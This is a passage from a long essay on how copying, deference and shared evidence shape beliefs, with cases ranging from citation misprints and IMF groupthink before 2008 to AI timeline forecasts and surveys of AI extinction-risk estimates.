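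An author may read a paper carefully and still copy its details from someone else's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they cannot prove otherwise. They argue that before the internet, copying an entry took as much effort as typing one from the original, so an author with the paper in front of her had no reason to copy. But an author who had read it in a library years earlier would have had a reason. Suppose that 20% of authors take their references from the original and that half of the rest have read it at some point. Then 60% have read the paper, but the misprints would be the same as if only 20% had.

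People also have good reasons to believe a famous result without opening the original paper. Kosterlitz and Thouless won a share of the 2016 Nobel Prize in Physics for this line of work. Physicists who copied the reference may have learned the theory from textbooks or checked it themselves. The misprints show that authors copied heavily even though the physics was sound, but not how they came to accept the theory.

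Mistakes in content are better evidence about beliefs. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study in which Hoerman and Nowicke examined a passage from a book by Ortega that two sociologists had quoted with three distortions. Of seven later papers that cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions. Those six authors had evidently copied Ortega's words, as well as the page number, from someone else. Similarly, in citation transmutation, an author who presents a hypothesis as a fact has either misread the original or taken the claim from someone who had already changed it.

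Authors who cite a paper that does not exist cannot have read it. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) describes one such paper with nearly 400 citations. Kroonenberg had come across it in a journal's guidelines for authors. Even in this case, the citing authors need not have copied the reference from one another, because many may have taken it from guidelines like these without seeing one another's papers.

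### One nonsense phrase with several origins

In November 2022 a Russian chemist commented online on the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which he had found in a paper on treating waste water. The phrase is nonsense, but by February 2025 nearly two dozen articles contained it or a close variant, according to Retraction Watch (2025). People who investigate scientific fraud call such a phrase a fingerprint, because it suggests a paper came from a paper mill, a business that produces fake research.

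Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud, suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a bad scan of a 1959 article. The article was printed in two columns, with "vegetative" on the left directly opposite "electron microscopy" on the right, and software that read straight across the page would have joined them. If this were the only origin, everyone who used the phrase must have got it, directly or indirectly, from that error.

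Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, accept the scanning error as one origin of the phrase but also describe a second. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique. Two Iranian papers used the nonsense phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, apparently because of a mistranslation. Most of the articles Magazinov's search found included authors from Iran. Two Iranian authors could have made the same mistake independently, so the phrase is much weaker evidence of copying among them than it first appears.

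AI language models are a third possible source. Snoswell and his co-authors gave several models excerpts from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Their test shows that an author could have got the phrase from a model, but not that any particular author did. The paper the chemist found cannot have come from ChatGPT, because OpenAI released ChatGPT after he posted his comment, at the end of the same month.

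An observer would need other evidence to find out how a given paper acquired the phrase. If the surrounding sentences also match an earlier paper, the author probably copied the passage. Retraction Watch reports that another investigator, Nicholas Wise, had matched the waste-water paper to an advertisement offering authorship for sale. That match is much better evidence of a paper mill than the phrase alone.

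### When people share a tool

Language models also invent references, and the same invented reference can appear in many papers. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes how, as a journal editor, he found an author citing him for a paper he had never written. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) discusses a non-existent paper attributed to Williamson and a colleague that had 43 citations in Google Scholar.

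Before language models, two authors who cited the same non-existent paper almost certainly had a common written source, but that inference is no longer safe. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* describes hallucinated references as predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Two authors who ask the same model about the same subject may therefore receive the same false reference without either having seen the other's work, though the shared error still shows that neither read the paper.

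Other shared tools, such as the faulty reference weight in the earlier laboratory example or past-vote weighting in polls, can have the same effect. An observer can often tell a shared tool from copying by finding out who used the tool and when. Laboratories that used the faulty weight before anyone had published a result cannot have copied the wrong mass from one another. A laboratory that calibrated its scales with a sound weight but later reports the same wrong mass probably copied it.

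## The International Monetary Fund before the 2008 crisis: dissent reported after the event

Citations cannot show doubts that people kept to themselves, so after a failure investigators often try to recover them by asking those involved. One thorough investigation of this kind examined the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose economists monitor the world economy and warn member governments about risks. From 2004 until the financial crisis began in mid-2007, the IMF's main messages were reassuring. In April 2007 it still forecast strong growth and thought that global risks had declined.

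In the official inquiry, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded that "a high degree of groupthink" had hindered the IMF in recognising the risks, as had poor analysis, weak management and too much deference to the governments of rich countries.

The office used "groupthink" to mean that a close-knit group considers issues within one paradigm and does not challenge its premises. Most IMF economists believed that market discipline would keep banks out of serious trouble and that crises were unlikely in advanced economies. If they believed this sincerely because they had learned the same economics, they could have agreed without copying one another.

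The evidence of suppressed dissent comes mainly from what staff told the Independent Evaluation Office. Several senior staff felt that expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Staff also said that nobody was penalised for a wrong assessment if it followed the prevailing view. This is the incentive behind reputational herding. Many expected management to side with a large member country in any dispute. A few governments had asked the IMF to replace the economist leading its work on their country, and staff across the organisation knew of these cases.

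### Testimony gathered after the crash

The Independent Evaluation Office drew on documents, semi-structured interviews and focus groups, and on workshops held between July 2009 and April 2010. It consulted current and former staff, members of the IMF's Executive Board, national officials and private financial firms, among others. It also used an October 2009 survey by one IMF department, whose countries were among the worst affected, of its own staff. Just under half of the department's economists agreed that their ideas and opinions were "considered and listened to".

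All of this testimony dates from after the crisis, so hindsight bias may have affected it. In the same survey, 98% of staff thought it important to prioritize work on vulnerabilities and crisis risks, a higher share than for fiscal or monetary policy. They answered a year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and would probably have ranked these subjects differently in 2006. Economists who had felt only vaguely uneasy also had a motive to remember clear doubts, as Kennedy's former advisers had.

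The evaluators treated agreement between sources as confirmation and discarded unusual views unless they found further support. This is a sensible way to establish what happened at a meeting, but it works less well for explaining a failure. The interviewees had lived through the same crisis and heard the same explanations of it, so they could agree on the cause even if none of them remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

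Some complaints about candour at the IMF predate the 2008 crisis, so knowledge of it cannot have influenced them. A 1995 report on the IMF's monitoring of Mexico found that its culture did not encourage frank discussion of risks, and a 1999 external evaluation urged its leaders to support staff who gave frank advice. However, these reviews followed earlier crises in Mexico and Asia, and the Independent Evaluation Office selected their findings because they seemed relevant to the new failure. The reviews make the later testimony more believable, but they don't show how many economists privately doubted the IMF's forecasts in 2006.

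### The same models and the same data

Economists inside and outside the IMF also used similar methods, which left out the same risks. The standard model for policy discussions included only a very simple version of money and asset markets. Stress tests, which estimate how well banks would survive a shock, typically ignored how trouble at one bank spreads to others. Two economists who had never met could both use these tools and find no danger.

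In a formal reply, staff at the IMF (2011) called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They pointed out that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also failed to see the crisis coming. Outsiders had no IMF career to protect, so fear of IMF managers cannot explain their failure. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *How Did Country Authorities View the IMF's Performance?* reports that national officials admitted to the same mistake. One told the evaluators, "Neither we nor the IMF staff exercised imagination."

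The staff had an interest in this explanation, since a mistake that everyone made is easier to excuse. They also complained that the evaluators had dismissed the role of missing data, such as figures on banks' hidden exposures. The evaluators had argued that staff ignored or misread much of the data they did have. They had also pointed out that the IMF estimated financial losses of up to $1 trillion in April 2008 without any more data. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the market for risky American mortgages had collapsed by then and economists knew where to look.

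The IMF's own reports from before the crisis allow a better comparison. One unit covered both Ireland and the United Kingdom, which had similar vulnerabilities. Its staff warned that an overheated property market threatened the Irish financial system. For the United Kingdom, they discussed how a fall in property prices might affect consumption, but not banks. A shared model does not easily explain this difference. Staff may have been reluctant to criticise a more powerful member, or may have sincerely trusted British regulators more.

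In Iceland's case, by contrast, the IMF's economists probably failed to see the danger. The country's banks had grown from about 100% of national income in 2003 to almost 1,000%, yet the IMF's 2007 report described the banking sector as well placed to withstand large shocks. Iceland had very little influence over the IMF, so fear of offending a powerful government is unlikely to explain this mistake.

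Staff also deferred to American and British officials because these officials had better information about individual banks. An economist who gives up her doubts for this reason behaves like someone in a cascade.

### Warnings on the record

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, warned publicly at a US Federal Reserve conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that financial innovation could make countries more vulnerable, according to the Independent Evaluation Office. He said a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to one another and cause a full-blown liquidity crisis. He considered such a crisis unlikely but very costly. The IMF put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated his views elsewhere, but they did not influence the IMF's work programme or its main publications.

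Rajan's speech shows that the IMF did not silence everyone who disagreed. It is weaker evidence about junior economists, because Rajan was on leave from a professorship at the University of Chicago and did not depend on the IMF for his career.

The lack of any follow-up to Rajan's warning is harder to interpret. The evaluators most often heard that staff had thought the danger improbable, mainly because most of them saw financial markets as inherently stable. If so, staff considered his view and rejected it, which is not suppression. Some people thought that colleagues had objected to Rajan taking the lead on financial issues. If they ignored his warning for that reason, they suppressed dissent by keeping a stated objection from being heard.

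Others at the IMF besides Rajan also raised concerns. In spring 2005 one member of the Executive Board described conditions as "the calm before the storm". That autumn an IMF department warned about bubbles that last long enough for institutions to believe in a "new paradigm". In 2006 most staff reviewers, along with management and many Board members, doubted a draft conclusion that financial innovation had made banks more resilient.

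These people stated their objections before the crisis, so the evidence does not depend on anyone's memory. Their objections seldom appeared in the headline messages, so outsiders saw less disagreement than there was, as with Lonergan's withheld poll. An observer with access to the internal reviews could have measured the difference in 2006 by counting the objections and checking how many appeared in the published reports.

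The evaluators also found that confidential discussions at the Board largely matched the public messages. The IMF was therefore probably not hiding serious alarm to avoid frightening the markets. But Board members represent the governments that staff were afraid to criticise, so an economist who held back in public had much the same reason to hold back in front of the Board.

### Measuring withheld doubts in advance

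The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), defines preference falsification as misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. He uses "knowledge falsification" for misrepresenting what one believes to be true. An IMF economist who expected a banking crisis but endorsed a reassuring forecast would be engaging in knowledge falsification.

Kuran also explains why the number of public objectors is a poor guide to the number of private ones. Suppose ten economists all doubt a forecast. The first will object whatever the others do, the second will object once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, until all ten have objected. Now suppose the second economist is slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues. Only the first objects, because each of the others is waiting for at least two objectors. An observer would see ten objectors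 in the first group and one in the second, even though everyone in both groups doubts the forecast and only one economist has become more cautious.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a view but wrongly think that most of the others accept it. In *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards and Firms' Strategic Persistence in Response to Low Firm Performance*, James Westphal and Michael Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors of American companies and found that they tended to underestimate how far their colleagues shared their concerns about the company's strategy. This made them less likely to raise those concerns.

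An organisation can test for both problems before it knows whether its forecasts are right. It first divides staff at random into two groups and asks both whether the official forecast understates the risks. One group signs its answers and the other answers anonymously. If 15 of 100 people who sign say yes, compared with 40 of 100 who answer anonymously, the difference of 25 percentage points has a standard error of about six, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Randomly assigning each person to one version matters because people who answer both may try to look consistent.

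The survey also asks each person to guess what share of colleagues privately think the forecast understates the risks. Comparing the average guess with the anonymous answers shows whether people know how common their doubts are. The invented figures below show four possible results.

| State of opinion | Doubters in signed answers | Doubters in anonymous answers | Average guess about colleagues |
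|---|---|---|---|
| Open disagreement | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| People hide doubts that they know are common | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| People hide doubts that they think are rare | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Sincere agreement | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The third row describes pluralistic ignorance, which the organisation could correct by publishing the anonymous result. Publication would help much less in the second row, where people stay silent for another reason, such as fear for their careers, even though they already know that colleagues share their doubts.

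The last row is consistent with common evidence, a shared method or a cascade. To detect a cascade, the survey would have to include the earlier question about what people would have concluded on their own.

Anonymity only helps if people believe in it. In a team of six, a manager may recognise an answer from its wording. Randomised response, a survey method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, offers more protection. In one version, each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes expresses a doubt. If a share *q* of the staff have doubts, the expected share of yes answers is

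*y* = 1/2 + *q*/2, so *q* = 2*y* − 1.

If 130 of 200 people say yes, *y* is 65% and the estimate of *q* is 30%. This estimate is less precise than one from honest answers to a direct question, with a standard error of about seven percentage points rather than about three.

The Independent Evaluation Office recommended a similar but simpler measure, in which an outside consultant would regularly survey the whole IMF and ask, among other things, whether staff felt able to challenge the views of the IMF and of governments. Any organisation, including an AI company, could run such a survey while the question its staff disagree about is still open. Later investigators would then have dated answers and would not need to rely on people's memories.

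### What outsiders publish after a leading scientist dies

Surveys of a group miss people who stayed away because they expected its leaders to reject their ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied such people indirectly. They identified 12,935 eminent life scientists, 452 of whom died early, while still active in research. They used PubMed's related-articles algorithm to map the small subfields in which these scientists had worked. They then compared about 3,000 subfields that had lost an eminent scientist with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

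After a star died, their former collaborators published about 20% fewer articles in the subfield. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and within about five years their extra articles had made up for the collaborators' decline. The newcomers' articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of the newcomers came from other fields.

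Early deaths make a good natural experiment because they are seldom related to the state of the evidence in a subfield. If a new discovery had drawn the outsiders in, they should have entered the comparison subfields just as often. The increase therefore suggests that the star's presence had kept some outsiders away. Few of the stars held posts, such as journal editorships or seats on grant panels, that would have let them block rivals directly. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. They were also less likely to enter tightly knit subfields, or those where the star's collaborators controlled funding and journals.

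This is evidence about barriers to entry, and the method is outcome-blind because nobody has to decide whether the star's theories were true. The evidence does not show that the theories were false, since a newcomer can write an influential article on a question the star never studied, or build on the star's results. Outsiders may also have stayed away while the star was alive because they thought the star was already doing the best work.

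The study does not show that outsiders had been hiding disagreement either. Some may have had objections for years, while others may never have thought about the subject until there was room for them. When outsiders stayed away because they expected a hostile reception, the field showed less disagreement than it would have if they had felt free to join. That would be true even if the scientists who remained agreed sincerely and reported their own evidence honestly.

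## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive: who relies on whom

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing AI research without human help. Nobody can yet check the long-range forecasts against the outcome, but forecasters often explain publicly where their numbers come from. An observer can therefore trace a forecast to its sources, much as Greenberg traced a medical claim through its citations.

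*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, an October 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that few people who state a timeline have worked it out themselves. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on risks from AI.) Its author suspected that people were treating one another's views as independent when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people".

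### The deference survey of 2022

The post invited readers to take a survey about whom they deferred to on timelines, meaning whose opinions they gave weight to without judging the arguments themselves. Ninety-one users of that forum and a related one, LessWrong, ranked the three people they deferred to most.

The two most common answers were the respondent's own judgment and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any of the others. Cotra's well-known 2020 report used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else. The results were broadly the same when the organisers gave more points to first choices than to third choices.

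The respondents chose to take part, so the results may not be typical even of forum users. The survey also probably missed a lot of indirect reliance. Someone who named a little-known friend may have been relying on Cotra through that friend. Someone who spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's framework could reasonably have named herself. One respondent later thought they had probably claimed an independent view after mostly absorbing the beliefs of people around them, including Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates. Forum users also tend to admire people who think for themselves, which gave respondents a motive to name themselves.

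Even people who listen to the arguments may be deferring more than they realise. A commenter on the post pointed out that someone who hears "AI is N years away" with technical reasons may accept the reasons mainly because she trusts the speaker. She also hears only the arguments the speaker chose to share.

Another commenter recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they expected AI to reach a certain threshold soon. They said that smart people they trusted had told them so, and the forecast turned out to have come from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The commenter had forgotten what the threshold was, but remembered that AI reached it about a year later. If the story is accurate, these people were copying a forecast that proved right, and a critic who looks for herding only after failed forecasts would have missed it.

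### Five forecasts from one report

Suppose five people forecast the year AI will reach some level, and all start from the same report. The report's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of four years. Each person then adjusts the estimate using her own judgment, which adds a separate error with a standard deviation of two years.

Each forecast has a typical error of √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 years. Averaging the five forecasts shrinks only the 2-year error that each forecaster added individually, leaving the 4-year error they share, so the average has a typical error of √(4² + 2²/5), or about 4.1 years. If the five errors were independent, the average's typical error would be 2.0 years.

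In general, *n* equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. Here *ρ* is 16/20, or 0.8, so the five forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Even a thousand people using the same report would be worth less than 1.25.

The five forecasts also look more certain than they are. They differ from one another by only about two years. An observer judging by this spread would expect their average to be off by about 0.9 years, but its typical error is more than four times that.

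People can make the same mistake when they combine probabilities. One commenter on the 2022 post suggested that someone with no other evidence should multiply her own odds by the other person's. That works if the two have separate evidence. But if five people read the same report and each concludes that the odds of advanced AI by 2040 are 2 to 1, multiplying their odds together gives 32 to 1, although the report supports only 2 to 1.

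### METR's measurements as common evidence

Since 2025 many forecasters have relied on measurements by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR estimates an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its first study, in March 2025, used tasks that take people from a few seconds to several hours, and fitted one trend line to AI models released over six years.

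Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's measurements to build a model of AI timelines. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher then published a simplified version of that model. Anyone who counts METR's data and the two models as three separate sources counts some of the same material more than once. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, also used METR's data to suggest that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) was about three years away.

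Second Thoughts complained in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that people widely took METR's first study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, when the study showed little about AGI. This shared mistake is much weaker evidence of copying than a repeated misprint, because anyone who sees a steep trend line may extend it too far on their own.

METR can also move many forecasts at once by changing how it measures. In January 2026 it introduced a larger set of tasks, which put the doubling time of the horizon since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The AI models had not changed, but METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A forecaster who expected nine more doublings before some milestone would have moved her date about ten months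 earlier, without copying anyone and without any new AI model. METR also skips some models, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so people who rely on its data lack evidence about the same models.

### How one group's forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. The project has since changed its forecasts several times and explained why. These forecasts use two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

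| Published | Change | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo moves later, to around 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | METR's new tasks, new AI models, a faster doubling time and, to a small extent, the opinions of researchers at AI companies |
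| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, and AI companies' revenue |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027; Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029 | A METR report on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic |

News reports made the December change look bigger than it was. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years from 2027. But 2027 was the scenario's most likely year, and Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he gave a 50% chance, was already 2028 when the scenario came out. The two measures can differ a lot. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his median was 2030. An observer needs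 to compare the same measure for the same milestone to tell whether a forecaster's view has changed.

The reasons for the April change are in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6, a new model from Anthropic, had impressed him. (For this he used tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard.)

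A simple calculation shows roughly how much each reason matters. If AI can now do three-hour tasks and a working year is 2,000 hours, a three-year task is about 11 doublings away, which takes 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year shortens the time by another six months. The project's model is more complicated, but in this example most of the change comes from a faster measured trend, and the rest from Kokotajlo's own assessment of a product that anyone could try.

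The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians also changed little, from a little over two years before the update to about two years after it. If one had been copying the other, the gap should have narrowed much more. People who react separately to the same news tend to move in the same direction and keep most of their disagreement, as these two did.

Two forecasts can move closer together without either forecaster copying the other. Between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who expected slower progress, moved his earlier. Their forecasts would have moved closer together without any contact between them if AI had advanced more slowly than Kokotajlo expected and faster than Erdil expected.

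### A deference that readers can measure

In the August update, one forecaster clearly relies on others. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become dissatisfied with METR's time horizon by the time of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. They gave more weight to coding uplift, how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies.

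In the simplest version of their method, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought the uplift was currently 2 and would be about 20 with an Automated Coder. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. He used five months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and another AI researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the doubling time was longer.

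An Automated Coder would arrive in about 15 months if the doubling time were 3.5 months, and in about 21 months if it were five. Deference therefore made the arrival date he got from this method about six months later. This counts as herding, but it may have been wise, because he thought Anthropic's staff probably overestimated the benefit of AI. Because he disclosed the adjustment, readers can undo it.

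They should also avoid counting the three men's forecasts as independent opinions. The AI Futures Project lists Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland as co-authors of a plan for managing AI that it published in July.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three. Someone who already expects a certain date may pick reasonable-looking inputs that lead to it. Lifland and his co-authors acknowledged this possibility in a footnote and said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output beforehand.

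### Data that readers have to take on trust

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

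Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to 2027 and named METR's report as the biggest single reason. They calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Forecasters who follow the evidence should revise their forecasts after a surprise this large.

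However, readers had to take much of METR's report on trust. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's team also had some internal disagreements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and outsiders cannot examine the redacted evidence to see who was right.

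People who changed their forecasts after this report were therefore responding partly to data and partly to METR's opinion of data the forecasters could not see. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. If it does, every forecast that relies on the report will be too early for the same reason.

Using several methods does not remove this problem. Lifland and colleagues applied six in November, and most pointed to 2027. One kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate of AI's contribution, another extended the recent pace of progress, and a third extended Anthropic's graph of the share of its research that AI had automated. These methods differ mathematically, but they depend heavily on what was happening inside one company.

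### Did forecasts follow data or people?

Forecasters who rely on evidence should change their forecasts when new data appear, while those who copy should also change theirs when a prominent person announces a new number without any new data. None of the changes published by the AI Futures forecasters is a clear case of copying, since each came with new measurements or a new method. But they usually publish every few months, so these updates don't show whether they changed their minds on the day the data came out or after talking to colleagues.

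In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argued that METR's report should not have surprised people so much. Anthropic had already estimated, in its documentation for a model released six weeks earlier, that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times. Anyone who ignored that figure and then sharply revised their forecast after METR's report was responding partly to who had said it.

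That can be reasonable, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a motive to make its progress look impressive, so confirmation from an outside group was new evidence. METR also included models that Anthropic had not released, and estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The timing therefore cannot show how much people changed their views because of the new information and how much because they trusted METR.

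According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also revised their views after the report. Christiano then gave three days of talks about the situation. He and Kokotajlo were among the people forum users had relied on most in 2022. Cotra now works at METR, though she described the investigation as her colleagues' work. If ordinary forum users changed their views in November, they could have been following METR's data, Christiano's talks or the AI Futures update. To tell these apart, an observer would need to know what each user believed on 4 November and on several later dates.

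A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a little evidence about how people use prominent forecasts. The commenter first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking their numbers more carefully, they found that they were close to Lifland on both main milestones, and added that their views were not very stable. People may often describe their opinions relative to well-known ones before working out what they think, but one comment cannot show how often.

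The timing of the 2025 shift towards later dates slightly favours common evidence over herding. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said in January 2026 that many others had moved their forecasts later over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. If so, many of them moved before Kokotajlo's group announced its change in December. But this is one person's impression, and he gave no names or dates.

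### Groups with little contact

When groups that rarely talk to one another change their forecasts in the same direction, common evidence is a more likely explanation than copying. Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, might seem to offer such a comparison. Over the year to July 2026, its median forecasts for general AI shifted to later dates, although in April the AI Futures authors had shifted theirs to earlier ones. At first sight, this suggests that Metaculus users were not following them.

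The comparison is weaker than it looks. Metaculus asks about a different milestone, and in December of that year the AI Futures authors moved their forecasts later. Metaculus users could have followed them in both directions and still ended the year with a later median. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also describes Metaculus as heavily used by the effective altruism and LessWrong communities, so its users are not a separate group.

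Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts from groups that probably have less contact with each other. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events), AI experts and the general public all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

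Todd explains his own early errors by saying that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to its earlier rate, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two. If people in other groups did the same, they would all have predicted too little progress without copying or consulting one another.

His results cannot rule out copying within each group, though, even with the test that Bernhardt and his co-authors used for stock analysts. Todd's forecast that AI would score 32% on a difficult mathematics test by the end of 2026 was higher than most, but AI had reached 94% by September. When the result is above every forecast, no forecast above the consensus is too high and every forecast below it is too low. The statistic *S* is then exactly one half, whether or not anyone herded.

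Even separate groups may be looking at the same measurements. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) answered questions about AGI and about METR's time horizon in the same round, so its members would have encountered METR's work even if they had never read an online forum.

### Measuring reliance directly

An experiment could settle more than any of these comparisons. A commenter on the 2022 post proposed collecting people's forecasts before and after they see someone else's. If a person first says 2040, sees a well-known expert's forecast of 2030 and changes hers to 2036, she has moved 40% of the way toward the expert's. A researcher could randomly assign people to see the expert's forecast alone, the expert's data without the forecast, or nothing new. Comparing the three groups would show how much people respond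 to the expert's forecast and how much to the evidence, years before anyone knows which forecast was right.

Forecasters can also make their public numbers easier to interpret. One participant in a 2026 forum discussion said they usually state probabilities close to what they believe before taking other people's opinions into account, to avoid starting a cascade of deference. They admitted that their own view is hard to separate from those opinions, because it came partly from talking to many other people. If forecasters published their probabilities both before and after taking others' opinions into account, with the date and the names of anyone they relied on, readers could see at least the reliance that forecasters know about.

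## Estimates of extinction risk from AI: how much experts agree

An estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity is much harder to check than a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, which can turn out right or wrong within the forecaster's lifetime. Nobody will be left to score the estimates if extinction happens, and if it doesn't, someone who gave it a 10% chance was not necessarily wrong. An observer who suspects herding should therefore start by measuring how much the experts agree, which can be done now.

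### The spread behind the medians

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2023 survey, based on answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

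The mean is so much higher because the answers varied widely. Kauk (2026) reanalysed these data in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the median answer to the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

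The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but this required few researchers to change their minds. In 2023 about 47% of researchers gave at least 10% on the three versions combined. Because many people answer in round numbers, the median jumped straight to 10% when that share passed one half.

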